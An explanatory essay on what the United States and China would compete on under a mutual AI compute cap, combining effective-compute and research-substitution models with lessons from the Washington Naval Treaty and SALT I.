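# What rivals compete on when AI compute is capped: algorithms, researchers, data and electricity

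## What a compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power, or "compute", that developers may use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI). Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Some researchers and campaigners want the United States and China to accept a cap together, because developers in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time. The usual reason for a cap is safety, because slower growth in compute might delay AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

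Besides chips, AI developers need good algorithms, skilled researchers, data and electricity, and they could still compete on these under a cap. The two countries have different strengths in these areas, so a limit that seems equal might favour one of them. Each government has reason to work out which one before it signs.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. In the basic form of training for a language model, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. When a user asks a question, the chips use the parameters to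 compute an answer piece by piece.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes less compute per token, about two FLOP per parameter, but it continues for as long as people use the model. This model's inference would match its training compute after 30 trillion tokens.

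The total number of operations is easily confused with the speed at which chips perform them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two, giving 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster (a group of linked chips) as figures that often appear in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, if no chip ever had to wait for data. Real clusters reach perhaps 40% of their nominal speed, so it would take about three days.

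What a cap restrains depends on where the negotiators place it:

- A cap per training run limits the FLOP behind any single model. A developer may still do as many smaller runs as it likes, and spend any amount on inference.
- A cap per cluster limits speed at one site, and a patient developer can train for longer.
- A cap on a country's whole stock of chips is much tighter, because experiments, training and inference all have to fit inside it.
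- A cap in electrical power limits the megawatts that data centres may draw. Each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt, so the amount of compute under such a cap creeps upward.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so a training run includes a great deal of inference. They also let finished models run longer on hard questions, which often gives better answers. A cap on training alone would not limit that extra inference.

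### Why proposals pick compute

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and devices that would stop any training run above a threshold. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and their paper argues for a pause, but their reasons for choosing compute hold up fairly well. Compute can be measured, training frontier models requires it, and a regulator can check it before a model exists. Tests of finished models for dangerous abilities come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

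Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, which works out to a doubling every five and a half months. Growth that steep is good evidence that developers found compute worth paying for, but weaker evidence that compute caused the progress in AI, since algorithms and data improved over the same years.

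Chips are easier to cap than ideas because they are physical objects. A chip sits in a building, draws power, gives off heat, and can be in only one place at a time, so an inspector can count the chips in a hall. The inspector has no such way to measure what engineers know, and that knowledge can be shared without being used up. When a researcher publishes a better training method, a rival who reads the paper has it too, and the first researcher loses only the head start.

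Few firms make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, and its best production lines depend on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controls on how chips are made, how they are distributed and who can use them. These include chips that stop at a set number of operations, a global chip registry, production quotas and identity checks on customers. They concede that some of these measures are not ready to use, and that the hardware changes are the least ready.

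The United States already imposes a one-sided version of a compute cap on China. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which it has changed several times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Because developers can rent compute abroad, counting the chips in a country doesn't measure how much compute its developers can use.

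China also makes chips. President Donald Trump said on 20 November that if American firms do not sell chips, the Chinese will "make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Export controls can slow Chinese production by withholding machinery, but they give no one a right to inspect Chinese factories. A mutual cap would need China's consent to count the chips made there, and the small number of Western and Taiwanese suppliers would be of limited help with that count.

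### The inputs that stay free

**Algorithms** are the methods by which developers turn compute into a working model. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which the developer divides parts of a model into many blocks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The model can then hold far more parameters without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute:

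effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a treaty caps a developer's physical compute, the developer can still double its effective compute by doubling the efficiency of its algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that such gains would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. They propose an expert panel that would revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. Two rival powers would find this harder to copy, because every revision would disadvantage one of them more than the other.

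The formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same pace regardless of compute. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the compute used and is barely noticeable in small models. If most of the important advances are of this kind, a cap slows efficiency gains as well as compute growth, and rivals benefit less from shifting effort to algorithms. Much of the disagreement about compute caps is about how many of the important advances are scale-dependent.

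**Researchers** produce the algorithms and know things that no paper contains. An engineer who has watched a large training run fail in its third week may recognise the early signs next time and save the run. If she changes employer, she takes that knowledge with her. Hiring is therefore one way to fast-follow, which means staying close to a leader by using what the leader has already found. Rivals can also fast-follow through publications or theft.

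**Data** once meant mainly text from the web, books and computer code. It now also includes reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. For example, an environment might be a collection of broken programs, each with a test that checks whether the model has fixed it. Developers can also get data from a competitor through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer gets some of that model's ability without repeating all the work behind it.

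**Electricity** is the least free of the four. Those 100,000 H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, need about 150 megawatts, and a country that cannot connect that load to its grid cannot use them. A cap on chips also limits how much power AI can use, so generating capacity beyond that limit adds nothing to AI. If the cap covers only single training runs, extra power is still useful because a country can keep adding data centres for inference.

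### Why an even limit can look like a bad deal

Governments judge an agreement both by what they gain from it and by their relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Suppose a cap lowers the risk of an AI disaster and is worth a net two points to the United States and six to China. The United States would sign if it considered only its own gain, but if it feared what China might do with the extra four points, it could refuse and give up its own two. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist most closely associated with this view, held that insecure states ask who will gain more. The worry should be strongest between two similarly powerful countries, because neither can expect a third country to make up the difference.

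The two governments have described the competition in opposite ways. President Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that it should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Bessent, back from the November summit, said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both remarks reflect national interests, since a race of catching up suits China, which has fewer advanced chips, while the United States has more to lose from a limit on them because it is ahead.

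A compute cap leaves algorithms, researchers, data and electricity unrestricted. A government that thinks it is stronger in these may see a cap as a relative gain, since the cap would limit compute, where it is weaker, but one that thinks it is behind in them will expect the cap to put it at a disadvantage.

### Two open questions, and no cap to observe

How far a cap would move the rivalry to the inputs that stay free depends on how well those inputs can replace chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. A value near zero means that it cannot, as extra cooks cannot replace missing flour. A separate question is whether a government judging who would win under a cap bases its judgement mainly on the free inputs, or instead on the size of the present American lead in compute, on fear of cheating, or on very little analysis.

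As of December 2026, the United States and China have no compute cap between them. In September, their leaders agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the technology but gave no details of their content or timing.

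These November understandings are thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for lasting human control of AI, but mentions neither the guardrails nor a limit on compute. VOA also reported that Trump said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that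 Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, which applies the logic of relative gains to a much smaller agreement.

The evidence on both questions is therefore indirect. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which limiting one input raises the value of the others, but not whether AI meets them. Rival powers have capped warships and, later, missiles, and historians know what they built instead. For AI itself, experiments have measured how much algorithms improve at a fixed amount of compute. The record of Chinese laboratories under export controls is perhaps the closest thing to a trial of a cap, although only one side faces the limit. Counts of researchers, data and generating capacity show where each country is strong, and draft agreements show which inputs the drafters tried to cover. Public statements are the most direct evidence of what governments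 expect, but they need the most care, because a government that expected to win under a cap would have good reason not to say so.

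## Theory: how a cap changes the value of the other inputs

In symbols, the formula for effective compute is

E = A × C

where E is effective compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. A developer who needed 8 units of compute last year, and needs only 4 for an equally good model this year, has therefore doubled A.

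Training compute has been doubling every five and a half months, which is about 4.5-fold growth a year. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency mostly grows between threefold and tenfold a year. If it grows threefold, E grows 13.5-fold a year. With C frozen, E would still triple every year, provided that the cap did not also slow algorithmic progress.

### Two states with unequal caps

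Suppose a treaty allows one state 10 units of compute and another state 5. They start with equally good algorithms, but the five-unit state is better at improving them: its efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, against threefold for the ten-unit state. After one year the ten-unit state has 30 units of effective compute and its rival 17.5. After four years the figures are 810 and 750. The two draw level when

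10 × 3^t = 5 × 3.5^t

which means that (3.5/3)^t = 2, and t = ln 2 / ln(3.5/3), or about 4.5 years. Both then have roughly 1,400 units. The five-unit state gains only about 17% a year on its rival, but the gain compounds, and in less than five years it cancels a two-to-one disadvantage in chips. A worse starting position would lengthen the wait. If the ten-unit state also began with algorithms 1.5 times as efficient, the initial gap would be three to one and the five-unit state would need just over seven years.

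All this assumes that each state keeps its discoveries to itself. If every advance reaches both states at once, A is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The ratio then stays at 2 to 1 however fast algorithms improve, so the treaty in effect fixes the ranking.

In practice, advances spread with a delay, and a longer delay widens the gap in effective compute. If efficiency triples every year and the five-unit state copies everything one year late, its algorithms are a third as efficient and its effective compute is a sixth of the ten-unit state's. If it shortens the delay to six months, the gap in effective compute falls to about 3.5 to 1. At that pace, a two-to-one advantage in chips is worth about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress, so the ten-unit state could gain as much from keeping its methods secret for that long as from its whole advantage in chips. If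 efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same advantage in chips is worth less than four months of progress.

### Who gains when better algorithms spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better algorithms help developers with a lot of compute as well as those with little. The paper examines how much performance a developer gets for its spending on training compute, which improves when chips get cheaper and when algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvement gave more people access to that level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also let anyone who still had $1,000 to spend train a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

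They illustrate this with a large investor in compute, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor can train models with capabilities that the other two still can't reach. In the two-state example with shared advances, the five-unit state keeps improving but stays seven and a half months behind the ten-unit state in what it can build.

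Pilz and colleagues start from three assumptions and then relax each one. The first is that budgets stay constant. In practice, the leaders had been raising theirs much faster than everyone else, which widened their lead, and a cap would stop them from widening it this way. The second is that all developers benefit equally from new methods. In practice, leading developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. The third is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. A state that steals the parameters of a rival's model, or downloads them after the rival releases them, does not have to train the model itself. Under a cap, theft could give the five-unit state a model larger than the treaty would allow it to train.

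A fixed ratio of effective compute could also matter less over time. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources, will approach the performance of the best models because each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement than the last. Diminishing returns alone are not enough to close the gap, however. Cunningham and colleagues report that each doubling of compute has raised capability, on the index they use, by a roughly constant amount over a very wide range. If that continues, a developer with twice as much compute as a rival will keep the same lead in capability. For the gap to close, each doubling has to add less than the last, or the task must have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters.

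Few of the uses that worry governments are like reading digits. Pilz and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum contest, such as high-speed trading, a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. If military or intelligence uses of AI work the same way, even a small lead would be worth competing for, and reaching last year's frontier would do little to help the state with less compute.

### What produces better algorithms

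The two-state example takes growth rates of 3 and 3.5 as given, but a cap may change them. Researchers test ideas for better algorithms by training models, usually smaller ones, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a product.

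Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this process with a function that economists often use for two inputs whose elasticity of substitution is constant:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Research output is a kind of average of compute and labour, and σ determines how much a shortage of either one lowers that average.

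With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 describes a project in which researchers spend half the time designing an experiment and the other half waiting for the chips to run it. Doubling the number of researchers halves the design time, so the project takes 75% as long and the laboratory completes 33% more projects a year. Even with unlimited researchers, the chips would take just as long to run the experiment, so output can at most double. At an elasticity of 0, adding researchers produces no gain, because every experiment requires a fixed amount of both inputs. Above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on much smaller models.

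The table below applies the function with equal weights. The first three columns of results hold compute fixed and multiply the number of researchers. The last column shows how many researchers a state with half its rival's experimental compute would need to match the rival's research output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 2× researchers | Output with 10× researchers | Output with unlimited researchers | Researchers needed with half the compute |
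|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | no ceiling | 1.6× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | no ceiling | 2× |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 32× | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× | no number is enough |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | no number is enough |

Doubling the researchers gives similar results at every elasticity except 0. The results differ more when a laboratory far more than doubles its researchers, or when a state tries to offset a large shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an elasticity of 0.83, where labour and compute are only mild complements, and puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace even with an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers. For a state with half its rival's compute, the elasticity determines whether hiring more researchers can close the gap in research.

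Nobody knows the true elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from the wages and computing costs of four laboratories. They got 2.58 when they measured experimental compute in operations, and roughly zero when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. The first measure assumes that tests on small models are good enough, so researchers can make progress with little compute. The second assumes that an idea has to work at nearly full size before anyone can trust it, so each test needs more compute as the largest models grow, and researchers can do little to reduce that need.

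The weight on compute is uncertain too. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, set it at 0.20, because American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they produce on pay. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%. But Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 image-recognition models and concluded that a competitive firm doing deep learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research in general. A weight taken from ordinary research organisations therefore probably understates how much a compute cap would reduce research output.

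Research output is still one step away from efficiency. Whitfill and Wu link the two with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

in which θ is a constant that sets the general level of productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower values mean that researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last. Efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if research output keeps growing as well. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues have algorithmic efficiency tripling each year while the number of researchers and the stock of chips for experiments also triple.

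These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of capping experimental compute. If chips and researchers have equal weight, with an elasticity of 1, and the number of researchers keeps tripling every year while the number of chips stays fixed, growth in algorithmic efficiency would settle at about 1.7-fold a year, down from threefold. With Douglas and Verstyuk's weight, it would settle at 2.4-fold. If both states in the earlier example slowed to the equal-weight rate, the five-unit state would need nine years to catch up instead of 4.5. No country can triple its researchers every year for long, so even these slower rates are optimistic.

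The effect of a cap therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If it is high, a government can still make progress by spending on salaries what it may no longer spend on chips, and competition for researchers intensifies. If it is low, new researchers have to wait for the same chips, and the cap slows algorithmic progress along with everything else.

### When the researchers are AI systems

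AI can also supply research labour. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a developer with I units of inference compute and algorithmic efficiency A can run A × I / c AI researchers, where c is the effective compute needed to run one. A cap on chips limits I, but A can still rise. If algorithms become three times as efficient at running models, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers, which may then improve the algorithms further.

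*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether this loop could speed itself up with both compute and the number of human researchers fixed. In the model, it does so only if AI systems take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and also become cheaper to run fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations across the plausible range of inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out experimental compute, which could easily be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues are a little more doubtful that the loop can sustain itself at present. They calculate that it would if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they put the recent figure at about 9% and rising.

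A state short of chips can train or recruit more human researchers, but it can't make up the shortage with AI researchers, because they run on chips. With equally good algorithms, a state with ten units of compute can run twice as many AI researchers as a state with five. As AI systems take over more of the research, the cap therefore increasingly limits research labor, which it had seemed to leave unrestricted.

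### How the unit of the cap decides what stays free

Whether a cap slows research depends on whether it covers experiments, which depends on the unit the cap is measured in. Algorithms, researchers and data are uncapped under all four units below, so the second column lists only what else is uncapped. The third column lists ways to replace the missing compute, and the last lists inputs that are useful only alongside chips.

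| Unit of the cap | What else stays free | What can replace the capped compute | What only complements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Number of runs, experiments, inference, chips, electricity | Better algorithms; longer inference on hard questions | Electricity, which supports more chips but not a bigger run |
| Number of chips | Speed of each chip, electricity | Faster chips; better algorithms; researchers, if σ is high | Electricity, up to what the permitted chips draw |
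| Cluster speed | Training time, number of clusters, electricity | Longer runs; training spread over several sites; better algorithms | Electricity for the additional clusters |
| Megawatts | Design and number of chips | More arithmetic per watt; better algorithms; researchers, if σ is high | Extra chips, which are idle without power |

A limit on FLOP per run might help research. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts near-frontier experiments, research gets harder as the largest models grow, because each full-size test takes more compute. If a treaty stopped the largest models from growing, each new batch of chips would allow additional full-size tests. Efficiency could then improve faster than without the cap, although total effective compute per model might still grow more slowly.

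A limit on the number of chips has the opposite effect, because a laboratory that wants more experiments must train a smaller model or serve fewer users. Researchers are much less valuable under this limit if the elasticity is low. A limit in megawatts has a similar effect but favors whichever side designs more efficient chips. It is also the only one of the four limits that immediately makes spare power stations worthless to AI.

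Data can either replace compute or complement it. A developer at the compute limit for a single training run has to halve the model's parameters if it doubles the text, so more text replaces very little compute. Better data replaces some, because a model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens. Distillation can work the same way.

### What the formulas cannot settle

The formula E = A × C leaves out advances whose benefit depends on scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improved training efficiency 10 to 50 times at large scale, while a later technique called multi-query attention did not improve it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls advances like the transformer compute-dependent. If such advances are common, the ten-unit state gains more from a shared discovery than the five-unit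 state does, and its lead grows beyond 2 to 1 even when nobody keeps secrets.

The research function has a similar weakness because it treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A state could have twice as many researchers as a rival but fewer of the people who matter, and L would not reflect the difference.

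The numbers in these models all come from years when compute was growing fast, and laboratories have never worked for long with a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive but would measure the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI also want experiments, because they think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of 2.58 and zero, which gives his view some weight.

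These models can estimate the return on an extra researcher under a cap, but none of them includes government decisions, so they can't predict how a government would use the money it saves on chips. It might hire researchers, buy submarines or cut taxes, or it might build a secret data centre if it fears that rivals will cheat.

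## History: what rivals did when treaties capped ships and missiles

Rival powers have capped their main weapons before, which freed money and engineers for other uses. Five naval powers limited battleships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in 1972. Both times the rivals kept competing in whatever the treaty didn't limit, although they would have done some of this without a treaty.

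In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in quantity, in which each state builds more of the weapons it already has, from races in quality, in which it replaces them with better ones. He argued that an agreement to limit numbers "tends to channel competition into qualitative areas", while limits on innovation push states back towards numbers. He thought limits on numbers also last longer, because a government can control how many ships it builds much more easily than the course of science. Under a compute cap, the number of chips would correspond to quantity and the algorithms to quality.

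Huntington compared an arms race in quantity to a marathon, which the state with more resources and determination usually wins. He compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because both sides start again with each new weapon. This helps the side with fewer weapons, at least for a while. In the 1850s France had far fewer warships than Britain, so it moved early to steam and then to iron armour. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain had nineteen to France's thirteen, and the two navies were back at their old ratio of three to two.

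A stronger power can avoid even that temporary loss by innovating first. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher proposed the Dreadnought, a battleship with only heavy guns, which would make the rest of the British fleet obsolete. Other navies were already planning such ships, though many in Britain thought the proposal reckless. Germany never had more than 64% of Britain's strength in the new type. The equivalent for a state that leads in chips would be to invest heavily in algorithms before a cap takes effect.

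Huntington also describes how Germany objected to what a proposed limit left unrestricted. In 1899 Russia suggested a five-year freeze on military budgets. Germany argued that Russia already had all the soldiers it needed and could still build railways to the German border, which would threaten Germany more than extra troops. This may have been partly a pretext, since a German delegate also told the conference that his country was growing richer and could easily afford its army.

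### Battleships and cruisers, 1922 to 1936

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, capped the total tonnage of capital ships, defined as warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. The signatories also abandoned their planned capital ships, and no replacement could exceed 35,000 tons.

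The treaty also capped aircraft carriers, but it put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. A navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. France had at first demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, and it accepted half of that partly because the other powers agreed not to cap the number of cruisers and submarines.

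Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States because the ratio restrained the United States more. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that mutual limits would force the Americans to shrink their fleet. Without limits, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three. The same reasoning applies to any state with less industry than its rival.

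Within two years all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the largest permitted size. Britain began thirteen between 1924 and 1927, two of them for Australia, and Japan began eight between 1924 and 1928, plus four smaller ones. The United States started more slowly, but Congress authorised eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. *Treaty Cruiser*, a page on the military reference site GlobalSecurity.org, notes that the treaty's maximum also became a minimum, because no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those its rivals could build.

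The cruiser race had causes besides the treaty. Britain had already designed cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons during the First World War, and according to *Treaty Cruiser*, these ships set the standard for other navies. Huntington adds that Britain compared its battleships with its rivals' but held that its need for cruisers came from the unique nature of its empire, so it would probably have built many cruisers whatever the treaty contained. The treaty does explain why several navies settled on almost exactly the same size of ship, and it left their shipyards with no new battleships to build.

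The Washington treaty also left the naval powers with unfinished hulls. Each power could convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers, and the United States turned two battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Twenty years later, carriers mattered more than battleships. Huntington thought the treaty had succeeded partly because many people, especially in the United States, already believed the battleship was past its peak. States give up a weapon more readily when they expect it to matter less, and few governments expect AI chips to matter less.

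The powers first tried to close the cruiser gap at Geneva in 1927. The United States wanted a few large cruisers with eight-inch guns, and Britain wanted more of the smaller kind with six-inch guns. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes how this difference deadlocked the talks and how the Americans then looked for a "yardstick" that could compare unlike fleets. At London in 1930 the negotiators gave each kind of cruiser its own limit:

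| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Each of the two larger navies therefore got more of the ships it preferred. The treaty also limited destroyers and submarines.

The London limits had effects that the negotiators probably did not want. Some limits were higher than what the powers already had, as the Peace Economy Project notes, and the United States began building up to its allowance. Japan had reached its limit for heavy cruisers, so it built large "light" cruisers with fifteen six-inch guns each, and later replaced the guns with eight-inch ones. The United States answered with a similar class. The London treaty (formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) also covered aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which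 the 1922 treaty had left out. Japan had laid down a small carrier in 1929 to exploit that gap.

Each time the powers extended the limits to more ships, they kept competing in the narrower set the limits did not cover. The system ended for political reasons while some ships were still uncapped. Japan, resentful of its lower ratio, walked out of the next conference, and the treaties expired at the end of 1936. Huntington points out that the ratio had not changed since 1922 but had become unacceptable to the people who took control of Japan in the early 1930s.

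### Launchers and warheads after 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Agreement* in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, both intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos and missiles on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the silo limits as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to scrap an older launcher for every one it added above a lower base level. Their totals for silos and submarines combined therefore stayed at about 1,710 and 2,350.

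These limits gave the Soviet Union more launchers, but they did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the number of warheads on each missile. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, and an attached understanding only stopped them from making silos more than 10–15% larger. The office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, prepared for criticism in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972). One objection it expected was that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threats of the coming years.

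Engineers had by then worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The device is called a MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. Its effect resembles that of better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips:

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

In the 1970s the United States quadrupled the number of targets its missiles could strike, without adding launchers, by putting several warheads on many of them, according to figures in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). Before 1970 it had 1,710 launchers, and each missile could strike one target. By July 1975, 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles carried three warheads each, which raised the total on ICBMs to about 2,150. The navy
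put sixteen Poseidon missiles into each of 31 of its 41 missile submarines. With about nine warheads per missile, these 496 missiles carried roughly 4,500 warheads. By the late 1970s, American missiles could strike about 6,800 targets.

The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. The next table lists the number of Soviet ICBMs, from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), beside Norris and Cochran's estimates of all Soviet strategic warheads, including those on submarines and bombers.

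| Year | Soviet ICBMs, without the oldest types | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,293 | 2,550 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 4,005 |
| 1980 | 1,398 | 7,488 |
| 1989 | 1,398 | 11,540 |

The number of ICBMs rose by 8% in seventeen years, while the number of warheads rose about four and a half times. The Pentagon, which counted more conservatively, put the totals at 9,200 U.S. and 5,000 Soviet warheads in January 1979, and at 9,000 and 7,000 two years later. By 1990 the United States had more than 12,000 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018).

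Closing the gap took far longer than it had with cruisers. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) contained an article on MIRVs, but Podvig judges that the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited them only moderately, and the US Senate never ratified it. Warheads themselves were not capped until the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. The United States had 5,916 warheads under START's counting rules by July 2009.

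### Whether American officials planned it

Earlier histories of SALT stressed the wish to cooperate with the Soviet Union. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), John Maurer draws on newly opened archives to argue that a central purpose of the talks for Nixon, Kissinger and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. They had to balance this aim against the views of colleagues who wanted cooperation, and they intended to keep deploying new weapons within the agreements.

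The terms of the agreement fit this argument well. The United States accepted fewer launchers while it led in bombers and warheads and was already installing MIRVs, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* lists the same advantages as compensation for the Soviet lead in launchers. An official who cared only about winning could have signed the agreement because of those advantages. But an official who mainly wanted to slow the arms race could also have signed it, because a freeze on launchers was what the two sides could agree on and satellites could check. The terms alone can't show which motive counted for more, so Maurer's case rests on what the officials wrote and said in private.

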